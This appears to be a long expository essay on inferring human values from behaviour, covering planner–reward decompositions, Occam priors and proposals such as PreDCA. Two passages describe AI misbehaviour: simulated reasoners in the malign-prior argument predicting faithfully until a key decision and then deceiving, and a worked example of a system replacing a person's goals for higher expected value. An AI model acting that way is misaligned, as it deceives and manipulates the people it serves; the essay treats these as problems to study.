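Armstrong and Mindermann begin with how detailed human error is. In one experiment on the anchoring bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. An account of a particular person has to give the size of this effect and reflect that it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair determines the person's regret in every possible situation, so it has to contain all this numerical information, whereas under each degenerate pair the regret is the same everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann think people underestimate how hard this is because they judge one another so easily.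 Social skills also feel simple but are very hard to program.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail isn't implicit in the person's policy, because judgements about what counts as a mistake depend on who makes them. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people depart from the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Any division of behaviour into values and mistakes therefore contains information about the person who made it, such as their culture, that the commuter's policy doesn't contain.

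Their last argument is that people have been looking for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour for thousands of years. The most explicit attempt is the economic theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want. Taken too far, it implies that a commuter who could have caught the train but missed it wanted to miss it.

The earlier draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS contained a theorem instead of a conjecture. The theorem assumed that the facts about a person's biases remain complex even for someone who already knows the policy. One reviewer called this a strong assumption with no justification, but found their later explanation convincing and raised the score.

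### The Occam sufficiency hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that none of the three arguments establishes the conjecture. He asks readers to consider what he calls the Occam sufficiency hypothesis, that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy. The hypothesis is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. If it is true, the shortest program for the policy runs the intended planner on the intended reward function. A degenerate pair built from that program must contain both plus a wrapper, so a search that tries shorter programs first would find the intended pair before the degenerate one.

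Kokotajlo points out that human behaviour is complicated too, so although the detail of human bias shows that the intended pair is long, the shortest program for the policy must also be long. Only the difference between their lengths matters. He adds that one description can contain more information than another without being more complex. For example, a program that prints a thousand 9s specifies a kind of loop, which the digits don't, but it is much shorter than the digits. The search for a simple rule has been long, but physicists haven't finished their search either.

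Armstrong answered with an analogy about two files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a portrait and a blank page, the other into the same portrait and a detailed map. The second file must be larger unless the portrait determines the map. The portrait stands for the policy, and the map for the facts about when the person goes wrong. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes the point in dispute. Under his hypothesis, anyone who has the shortest program for the policy can read the person's mistakes from it, so the map adds almost nothing to the file's size.

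An identity in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* helps to locate the disagreement. Write x* for the shortest program for x, and K(y | x*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x*. Up to a constant,

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*)

Since a pair determines its policy π, this gives, again up to a constant,

K(intended pair) = K(π) + K(intended pair | π*)

The last term is the number of bits needed to specify the intended pair, given the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is large, while under Kokotajlo's hypothesis it is close to zero.

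Armstrong conceded that a simple route from the policy to the facts about bias might exist, but took people's failure to find one as evidence that none exists. That evidence is weak because "simple" here means short to state, not quick to carry out. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is 10,000,000 bits long. Given the policy and that length, which takes about 50 bits to state, one could recover a shortest program by running all programs of that length side by side until one printed the policy. No real computer could finish the search. Nobody has seen the shortest program for a person's behaviour, so we know little about whether it contains anything like values.

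### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also argues that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by combining laws L with initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Degenerate explanations exist here too. The initial conditions could be an empty void and the law "E happens", or the initial conditions could be the whole of E and the law could do nothing. Both can use the shortest program for E, so both are nearly as short as the shortest explanation. If this discredits Occam's razor for inferring values, it should also discredit it for inferring the laws of physics, which few people would accept.

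Kokotajlo notes that physicists want to answer what-if questions as well as make predictions. For example, they may want to know whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the codes had appeared on the internet. A degenerate explanation of E, such as the law "E happens", still predicts E, but under that law changing the initial conditions never changes anything.

A commenter on the exchange gave a better reason to treat the two cases differently. The laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next one, so the history of the universe contains a huge number of examples of the same laws operating. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, and each person provides only one example, in which the reward function is hidden. Nobody can give the commuter different values and observe what policy the same planner produces.

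This difference makes a version of Kokotajlo's hypothesis more plausible for physics than for values. A program for E is much shorter if it states the laws once and reuses them at every moment, so the shortest program probably contains separate laws. Reuse also shortens descriptions of people, since the weather rule covers many mornings, but that doesn't mean the shortest program would sort a person's dispositions into wants and mistakes.

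Another commenter doubted that people contain a reward function at all, and would be astonished if human behaviour came from trying to maximise one. If it doesn't, the shortest program for a person's policy might describe habits and brain circuits, with no part that corresponds to values. The intended pair would then need extra bits to specify which dispositions count as values. Armstrong, too, sees dividing a person into a planner and a reward function as a way of looking at them, not a natural fact about them.

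This seems a stronger reason to believe the conjecture than any of the three in the paper. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He expects the simplest account of a person to have many components, and thinks people would have to debate which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. He therefore suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, although he doesn't think Armstrong and Mindermann have shown this.

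### The odds if the intended pair is shortest

Suppose the hypothesis is true and the intended pair takes m bits. A degenerate pair that takes m + c bits has weight 2^(−(m + c)) under an Occam prior, so the intended pair is 2^c times as probable. Both pairs predict every action equally well, so observing more behaviour never changes this ratio.

The table assumes four rivals, each exactly c bits longer than the intended pair: the three degenerate pairs and the reversal of the intended pair.

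| c (bits) | Odds against each rival | Intended pair's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9996% |

By the theorem's definition, a smaller c makes a language more reasonable, but it also allows worse odds for the intended pair. Even so, these four rivals would do limited harm. If each minus sign takes 8 bits, the intended values are 65,536 times as probable as the reversed ones. An assistant unsure only about the sign would still rank the commuter's routes correctly, as it did at odds of 4 to 1. The zero reward has no effect on the ranking.

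If the conjecture is true, however, and the intended pair is 1,000 bits above the minimum while c is 200, then each degenerate pair is at least 2^800 times as probable as the intended one, and watching the commuter for longer doesn't help.

### Many accounts of nearly the same length

Armstrong isn't much worried about the three degenerate pairs themselves, because two bits of extra information would exclude them. But he expects other pairs that are almost as bad to take their place. Anyone who added enough information to exclude those too would more or less have defined the intended pair by hand.

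Less extreme rivals appear in an example by Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. They bid more for milk chocolate than for dark, and more for either kind after hearing a high number. The effect of the number could be a bias, or the person could enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The higher bids for milk chocolate have three possible explanations:

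- The person prefers milk chocolate.
- The person prefers dark chocolate, but the words "sweet" and "sour" in the descriptions distort their bids.
- The person would prefer dark chocolate, but those words change how much they actually enjoy each kind.

Combining these with the two explanations of the number gives six planner–reward pairs with the same policy.

An experimenter could let the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys matching their bid to it should choose a low one and pay less, while a bidder who is biased without knowing it might choose at random. But a rational bidder with some additional preference might also choose at random. Armstrong says this explanation seems contrived only because we already assume that people want money and are fairly good at getting it.

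The essay *Preferences and biases, the information argument* describes "people are always fully rational" as strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. The theorem shows only that the fully rational explanation is within c bits of the shortest, and under Kokotajlo's hypothesis that explanation is slightly longer than the intended pair.

One commenter argued that if N decompositions have similar complexity, the chance that the correct one is also the simplest is about 1 in N. Kokotajlo replied that many of these decompositions would just be good theories with pointless twists added, and that a search for short theories would find the originals before the twisted versions.

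A result in *From Philosophy to Program Size* supports Kokotajlo's picture. For any object, at most roughly 2^d programs are within d bits of the shortest one, and each is easy to obtain from any other. But a change that takes few bits can have large consequences for values, since two minus signs are enough to reverse everything a person wants.

Even if the intended pair is the shortest, its rivals can have a large combined weight. If 1,024 rivals are each 10 bits longer, together they weigh as much as the intended pair and reduce its share to a half. Another 1,048,576 rivals, each 20 bits longer, would reduce it to a third. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves the coding theorem, which bounds the total weight of all programs for an object by a constant times the weight of the shortest one. So if the intended pair is the shortest, its share can't fall below some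 fixed minimum, however complicated the person is. But if the constant were 2^50, that minimum would be too small to be useful.

Many equally long rivals would also be evidence against Kokotajlo's hypothesis, because an object with many long descriptions also has a short one. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states this informally. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states more exactly that if at least 2^r programs of at most L bits output the same object, its shortest program is at most about L − r bits long.

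Suppose a person has 200 biases, and describing any of them as a taste instead leaves the length of the pair unchanged. There are then 2^200 pairs of the same length, and the policy has a program about 200 bits shorter than the intended pair. The learner would assign each of the 200 dispositions a 50% probability of being a mistake, though it could still infer the rest of the person's values correctly.

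If each change from bias to taste added 5 bits instead, the intended pair would be the shortest in this group, but its share would be only 0.2% because the many slightly different pairs would together make up the rest. The learner would still be 97% sure of the right answer about each bias considered separately, so the probability of the exact intended pair can be a poor measure of how useful the learner's conclusions are.

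### What people say about their own values

Another commenter suggested that a planner–reward pair should have to fit what people say about themselves as well as what they do. People say things like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching television", and nobody sincerely reports having no preferences. This requirement seems to exclude the degenerate pairs.

Armstrong (2020) answers in *Learning human preferences* that the theorem applies to speech too. The stored policy already predicts every sentence the commuter will say, including "I like the scenic route when it's dry". A simple explanation of all human writing about preferences is that people are always rational and write these texts as "speech acts" that need not be true. We read a dishonest politician's speeches in much the same way.

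Even honest statements need interpretation. Armstrong quotes Herodotus, who wrote that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before using this as evidence about human preferences, a reader would consider whether the quotation is genuine, what experience Herodotus had of war, and how warfare has changed since. Weighing these questions already requires some understanding of beliefs, preferences and biases.

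If a learner assumes that people describe their preferences correctly 90% of the time, hearing the commuter say "I like the scenic route when it's dry" multiplies the odds in favour of that preference by 9. But the reversed pair can include a speaker who misreports their preferences 90% of the time. This person wants the short route on dry days, but usually takes the scenic one and claims to like it. The statement is equally probable under both pairs, so the odds don't change unless the learner assumes that people are mostly honest and know what they want.

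A reader of Armstrong's essay proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Many people spend money that they would approve of saving. If their actions and their approval reflect the same values, the difference must come from bias. The comparison could reduce the number of assumptions a learner needs, but it still assumes that the values are the same, and it can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally.

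Sometimes a shorter account of a person's motives seems better than the one they give themselves. Kokotajlo describes someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. If the person really cares, each of these facts needs a separate excuse. The account in which they want others to think they care is much shorter, and it also predicts what they say. Many people would accept the shorter account, so Kokotajlo doesn't regard this as a counterexample to his hypothesis.

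### Very short programs that simulate other reasoners

One of Kokotajlo's doubts about his hypothesis comes from an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Mark Xu explains it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) by listing four kinds of program that could predict what a person types next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the entire universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and a whole universe may be easier to specify than one planet in it. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes could describe a simple universe in which beings with goals evolve. Those beings might predict accurately until an important decision depended on their predictions, then change them to influence it.

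In Kokotajlo's version, the beings simulate our universe and write down one person's policy in flaming letters. A program could then run their universe until the letters appeared and copy them out. If this were the shortest program for the policy, the hypothesis would be false, because the program would be a shorter way to produce the person's behaviour than the intended pair.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth reports becoming somewhat more sympathetic to the general worry, but still lists several obstacles. The other universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants would need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Wyeth guesses that the problem probably doesn't arise in practice.

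Kokotajlo suggests using something like a speed prior, which also penalises running time, because a human mind is finite and has to work quickly. How much this helps depends on the size of the penalty. Under Levin's Kt, a simulation of 10^120 steps adds only about 400 bits, so the prior could still favour it if it saved more than 400 bits in describing a policy that is millions of bits long. A strict time limit would exclude that simulation, but as a commenter on Wyeth's essay points out, it would also exclude a full simulation of our own universe, so the learner would have to rely on faster approximations.

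The stored policy's complexity stays close to the minimum under such penalties, but Kokotajlo replies that the intended pair might still be the simplest once running time is counted. Even then, the reversed pair would be only slightly more complex under Kt.

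## Assumptions that can be added to simplicity

People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, although the theorem about degenerate pairs applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, because it leaves no room for systematic bias, and simplicity too weak. They hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards would let a learner infer the rest from data.

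An added assumption has to rule out the accounts in which the commuter wants nothing, never errs or gets everything wrong, as well as the reversal of the intended pair. It should also be short, because a long list of what counts as a mistake would amount to defining the intended pair by hand.

### Noisy but competent choice

The noisy choice model is the most common assumption of this kind. It consists of one formula and the condition that β is positive, which means that people choose what is better for them more often than what is worse. The condition is a normative assumption, because negating both β and the reward function predicts the same choices, so observed choices can't provide evidence against it.

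The condition on β excludes the double negative and every other reversed pair. The model also excludes the stored policy, because a commuter with a reward of zero would take each route half the time. It doesn't exclude obedience, the account in which the person never makes a mistake. Rawat and Rust give a formula that fits any noisy chooser perfectly (with β = 1):

estimated reward of action a in state s = log of the probability that the person takes a in s

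If the commuter takes the scenic route on 90% of dry mornings, this formula gives the scenic route −0.11 and the short route −2.30. With this difference of 2.2, the model predicts the scenic route 90% of the time. The formula works equally well if the commuter's choices are mistakes.

An Occam prior penalises a reward function that copies a complicated policy, but this only helps against irregular mistakes. Suppose that over 200 mornings the commuter takes the scenic route on all 120 dry days and the short route on all 80 wet ones. On the 24 dry Mondays, the scenic route is a mistake, because the commuter has again forgotten the school traffic. The true reward function needs an extra clause about Mondays, which might take 8 bits, and the commuter violates it 24 times. At an error rate of 10%, those violations add 76 bits to the message. The plain weather rule therefore gives a message 84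 bits shorter, and the learner assigns almost all its probability to the commuter liking the scenic route on Mondays.

Armstrong and Mindermann report that noisy rationality nevertheless explains human behaviour better on various data sets. But they cite a 2017 result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the whole approach of treating human preferences as basic. One of the four theses it attributes to that approach is that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.

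### A list of known biases

One could instead give the learner a model of each known bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) starts with the usual Bayesian inference of rewards from choices. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this paper and a companion paper from the same year identify particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, while inferring the person's preferences.

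A hyperbolic discounter divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and the commuter passes a bakery. Eating a pastry gives a reward of 5 immediately and −9 one step later, when the commuter feels ill. At home, three steps before the bakery, the pastry's value is 5/4 − 9/5 = −0.55, so the commuter plans to walk past. At the counter, its value is 5 − 9/2 = 0.5, so the commuter buys it. With an ordinary discount factor γ, the value would be 5 − 9γ at the counter and γ³ times that at home, so it would have the same sign in both places.

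A learner that models only ordinary discounting will infer that a commuter who buys pastries likes them on balance. If the learner also models hyperbolic discounting, it can infer that the commuter would be better off without them, especially when the commuter sometimes takes a longer route to avoid the bakery.

That conclusion depends on the model's built-in judgement that the calm plan made at home reflects the person's values and the purchase is a lapse. The same choices also fit a commuter who always chooses rationally but whose tastes change at the smell of pastry. Researchers can estimate k from the data only after deciding that hyperbolic discounting is a bias.

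If none of the planners on the list ignores or reverses the reward, the list excludes the stored policy and the reversed pairs. It is also fairly short. If each bias takes 100 bits to describe, 300 biases take under 4 kilobytes, plus the space needed to specify how strong each bias is in each setting. A bias missing from the list will look like a preference. Researchers have extended the list one item at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan on the bias caused by hierarchical planning, and work by Andreas Hula and colleagues in which players of simple economic games infer how far ahead their opponents plan and how impulsive they are.

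Economists often make the opposite assumption, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It lets a researcher estimate people's beliefs from data on what actually happens. But if a commuter takes the scenic route because he wrongly thinks it is quick, the researcher will attribute his choice to a love of scenery.

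A single principle, resource rationality, might replace the list. It holds that people make the best use of limited computing power, so many apparent biases could be efficient shortcuts in the environments where humans evolved. The principle is short, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it extremely difficult to apply. They also say it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

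### Planners learned from known goals

A learner could also infer the planner from data instead of starting from a list. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt, by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), as promising. It uses a planner with many adjustable parameters. The planner starts out noisily rational, and training adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The method relies on assuming either that the person is close to noisily rational or that the learner can first train on behaviour whose reward function it knows.

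Professional tennis is a real case of a known goal, since it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues (2025) used this assumption to infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

Behaviour under a known goal provides evidence that ordinary behaviour doesn't. Suppose someone asks the commuter to take whichever route is quicker on each of 20 mornings, and the commuter gets 19 right. With an error rate of 10%, this result multiplies the odds against a reversed planner by 9^18, or about 10^17. A stored policy that always returns the commuter's usual choices also fails to explain the results, because the commuter's behaviour changes with the goal.

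A planner could still pursue assigned goals well and act against the commuter's own goals, but its description must include a rule for when to switch. If that rule takes 15 bits, an Occam prior favours the ordinary planner by 32,768 to 1. Known goals also let us observe the same planner with several reward functions, so describing the planner once and reusing that description saves bits.

All this assumes that people adopt the goals they are given and make the same kinds of mistakes with them as with their own. Both assumptions are normative and can be stated in one sentence, but they can fail in ordinary situations. A commuter who forgets about school traffic on the way to work might check the traffic report when paid to deliver a parcel. A planner learned from the deliveries would not include this forgetfulness, so the learner would again conclude that the commuter likes the scenic route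 on Mondays.

The assumption that people are close to noisily rational depends on how one measures closeness, and that measure depends on how the designer parametrises the planner. The choice of parametrisation therefore affects the assumption much as the choice of language affects description length.

### What stays open when the planner is right

Even a correct planner may not determine the reward function, because noisy choices reveal only differences in value. With 100 states and 4 actions, a policy contains 300 independent numbers, but the reward function contains 400. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers often supply the missing 100 numbers by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state.

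If the commuter takes the preferred route on 90% of mornings and the anchor sets the short route's reward to 0 in all weather, the scenic route is worth 2.2 on dry days and −2.2 on wet days (again with β = 1). A learner will then predict that the commuter would be happier in a drier town. But if this is the commuter who loves rain, and the short route is worth 5 on wet days, the commuter would be happier in a wetter one. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even if the model fits perfectly, and that the model's predictions for new situations may be wrong too.

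They also report results from 2021 and 2026 showing that behaviour determines some what-if predictions even when it doesn't fully determine the reward function. Someone who needs only those predictions therefore doesn't need an anchor.

### Weighting a reward by the person's competence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, takes an approach that doesn't specify a planner at all. It assumes only that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the intelligence of an agent by comparing it with randomly drawn policies. They use losses, and in terms of a utility function U the definition is

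g = −log₂ [probability that a random policy does at least as well under U as the agent's own policy]

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10 bits. Kosoy's later protocol for AI alignment, PreDCA, combines this with an Occam prior:

weight of U is proportional to 2^(−K(U)) / [the same probability] = 2^(g − K(U))

A utility function therefore scores well if it is simple and the person is unusually good at satisfying it.

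In the original route example, a random policy can be a coin flip on each of the 20 mornings. The weather rule matches 19 of the commuter's choices. Of the 1,048,576 possible records, 21 match the rule at least that well, so g is about 15.6 bits. The table uses the earlier description lengths, with 1 bit each for a minus sign and the zero reward.

| Reward function | Length (bits) | Random policies that do as well | g (bits) | g minus length |
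|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers scenic when dry, short in rain | 10 | 21 in 1,048,576 | 15.6 | 5.6 |
| Prefers whatever was chosen that day | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Zero | 1 | All | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 75% | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| The weather rule reversed | 11 | All but 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0 | −11.0 |

The weather rule outweighs the day-by-day record by about 49 to 1 and has 97% of the total weight. The zero reward gains nothing because every policy satisfies it equally well, and the reversed rule gains almost nothing because the commuter satisfies it very badly. One short formula leaves all the degenerate accounts in this example with little weight. Like the condition on β, the formula is a normative assumption, because it treats people as competent, which no behaviour can prove.

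### The choice of random policies

Coin flips become a bad baseline when there is a lot of behaviour. Suppose someone makes 100 million yes-or-no choices according to a policy that takes 10 million bits to describe. The obedience reward gains 100 million bits over coin flips and takes 10 million to describe, for a net gain of 90 million. A reward function that takes 1 million bits to describe and treats 5% of the choices as mistakes gains only about 71 million, for a net gain of about 70 million. The obedience reward therefore scores about 20 million bits higher.

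Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior instead. The person's policy then has a weight of about 2^(−10,000,000), so no utility function can gain more than about 10 million bits. The obedience reward gains roughly as many bits as it takes to describe, so it scores close to zero.

The new baseline causes trouble in easy problems. If a policy for the commuter takes as many bits to state as the matching reward function, then g falls to about 10 bits for the weather rule and stays at about 20 for the day-by-day record. Both score close to zero, so the learner can no longer tell which is better. More generally, a program that searches for the best policy under U is only slightly longer than U, so g can't exceed K(U) by much if the learner's model of the environment is simple and a computer can complete the search.

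One solution, which Kosoy has explored, is to penalize policies for computing time as well as length. In chess, for example, a few lines can define a win, and a short program could in principle find the best moves by searching every possible game, but it would take far too long to run. A program that plays well at a normal speed is much longer. With the time penalty, a good player would therefore get a high score for wanting to win, which seems right. The commuter's problem is so easy that the penalty might not help there.

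Much of the ideal calculation is uncomputable, including K(U) and the simplicity prior over all policies. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of Kosoy's research programme, proposes a related measure of how agent-like a policy is that also relies on the Kolmogorov complexity of utility functions. With a restricted language and policies drawn by coin flips, a learner can estimate g by sampling, but it would need about 50,000 random policies to find one that does as well as the commuter under the weather rule. For a record of 200 mornings with 10 exceptions, it would need about 10^44. The commuter's case has an exact formula, but most problems in which actions affect later states do not.

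*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related but more practical idea, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It adapts the framework behind noisy choice to measure goal-directedness with respect to either one known utility function or a whole class of them. The paper provides algorithms for computing this measure and demonstrates them in small experiments.

### Systematic mistakes and manipulation

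Competence weighting handles the Mondays no better than noisy choice does, because it favours accounts in which people succeed over accounts in which they regularly fail. Over the 200 mornings with school traffic, the plain weather rule matches every choice and gains 200 bits over coin flips. The true reward function matches 176 choices, gains only 97 bits and is also longer, so the learner will be even more confident than before that the commuter likes the scenic route on Mondays.

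PreDCA assumes that the person's competence is within the human range, mainly so that the system doesn't mistake a far more capable agent for its user. Such an upper limit would also count against explanations of behavior in which the person never makes mistakes. But someone would have to specify how competent people are, perhaps separately for chess, diets and commuting, which would bring back much of the detail that the formula was supposed to avoid.

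Manipulation causes a related problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that can change how a person behaves, through misleading advertisements or, in the extreme, brain surgery. Afterwards the person expertly pursues a new goal. The person may still be rational and have always wanted this goal in such circumstances, or their values may be the same as before and the system has overridden them. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but the first scores better on a measure of competence.

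Even a small probability of that account can matter. Suppose the system thinks there is a 1% chance that whatever the person ends up pursuing is what they truly want. Leaving the person alone is worth 5. Replacing their goal with a very easy one is worth 10 if the account is right and 4.98 if it is wrong. The expected value of replacing the goal is 0.1 + 4.93 = 5.03, so the system replaces it. In PreDCA, Kosoy tries to remove this incentive by taking the person's values from before the system starts, when it can't yet have influenced them.

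Kosoy and Appel's framework also requires that a world in which more computations run is never worse than one in which fewer do, other things being equal. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. Having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having one must be at least as good as having neither. The framework therefore can't represent someone who would rather have no experience than be in the green room. More generally, it implies that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. Many people can imagine worse futures, and Kosoy calls this apparent contradiction the strongest objection to the theory.

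### Looking inside the decision

So far the learner has had data only on what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what information about how people decide might add. Alice is playing Texas hold'em against Bob and must call or fold, which ends the hand. The shared cards are 7♥, 10♣, 10♠, Q♣ and K♦, and she holds K♣ and K♥, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Based on the cards alone, the chance of that is 1 in 990, but Bob has been playing very confidently.

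Suppose Alice calls in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing a lot of money to him, and think, based on his confidence, that he will beat her. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
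| Evidence she uses | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| She calls if her estimated chance of winning is | Above 50% | Below 50% |

If Alice were a computer program, anyone who could read it could see which column applied. Armstrong and Mindermann add that names in the program, such as "Bob's behaviour" or "chance of winning", must mean what they appear to mean. For a human, someone would first have to find out what the corresponding brain activity stands for.

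Without the labels, the program in the first column only computes a number from the cards and calls if the number is above 0.5. An observer could check that the number rises with the strength of Alice's hand, so it probably estimates her chance of winning. But Alice might want Bob to win, estimate her chances correctly and have the final comparison the wrong way round. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that the final step serves her goals, which is the same assumption as β being positive, applied to one step inside the brain.

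In practice we would learn more about Alice by watching her play other hands, for example when she knows what cards Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret other people's behaviour.

Data from inside the brain alone don't exclude the stored policy, since a longer stored policy can reproduce brain activity along with actions and speech. The learner also needs a rule that the planner and the reward function must correspond to computations the person actually performs. In principle, the rule could use Kosoy and Appel's formal test for whether the physical world runs a given program, which is, roughly, whether the world would look different if the program had a different output. The rule is short, and it excludes a stored policy for Alice if her brain really does estimate a probability and compare it with a threshold.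 But the rule is of little use without a dictionary that translates brain activity into ideas such as "winning", and the dictionary would be much longer than the rule.

### Inferring values from other values

People also have many values that they never get a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want one either, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values, such as health. Statistics about similar people can predict someone's taste in music, but they are little help with unprecedented events, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

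His proposal is to infer values from other values. People want many things only as a means to something else, so the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if o doesn't occur, according to the person's own beliefs. In his main example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine reduces her risk from 15% to 5%. The impact of the vaccine is then −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1. If the injection itself is worth −0.3, being vaccinated is worth 0.7 to her.

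A learner can use Miriam's aversion to flu to predict that she will get vaccinated, or use her vaccination to infer that she doesn't want flu. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that she finds vaccination itself rewarding, just as it might infer that the commuter enjoys the north exit.

This structure works well with a simplicity prior. Suppose the commuter takes the short route in the rain, carries an umbrella, wears waterproof shoes and waits in doorways during showers. Describing these habits as four separate preferences, at 10 bits each, takes 40 bits. "Dislikes getting wet" might take only 12 bits if the learner already has a model of what keeps people dry. The shorter description also predicts that the commuter will use the scenic route in the rain once the city builds a roof over it.

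It can also help identify mistakes. De Font-Reaulx imagines that Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the learner already knows that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the better explanation. The obedience account does not allow for such mistakes. To recognize this one, though, the learner first needs a reliable way to find out that Ben hates anchovies.

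The structure doesn't exclude the other degenerate accounts. Both formulas are linear in the values, so reversing the sign of every intrinsic value also reverses every derived value, and the equations still hold. In this reversed account, Miriam wants flu, dislikes the vaccine because it prevents flu, and gets vaccinated because she always does the opposite of what she wants. Setting every value to zero also satisfies the equations. A separate assumption of instrumental rationality, that people act to get what they want given their beliefs, excludes these accounts.

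De Font-Reaulx supports the structure with neuroscience studies in which expected-value calculations explain much of human motivation. These studies are evidence about how people form their preferences, but they don't settle which preferences an assistant should serve, and he leaves a question of this kind open. Suppose someone values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. The assistant could help them smoke, as they want now, or act on what they would want if they knew the truth. Either rule is short enough to add to a learner, but choosing between them requires a normative assumption.
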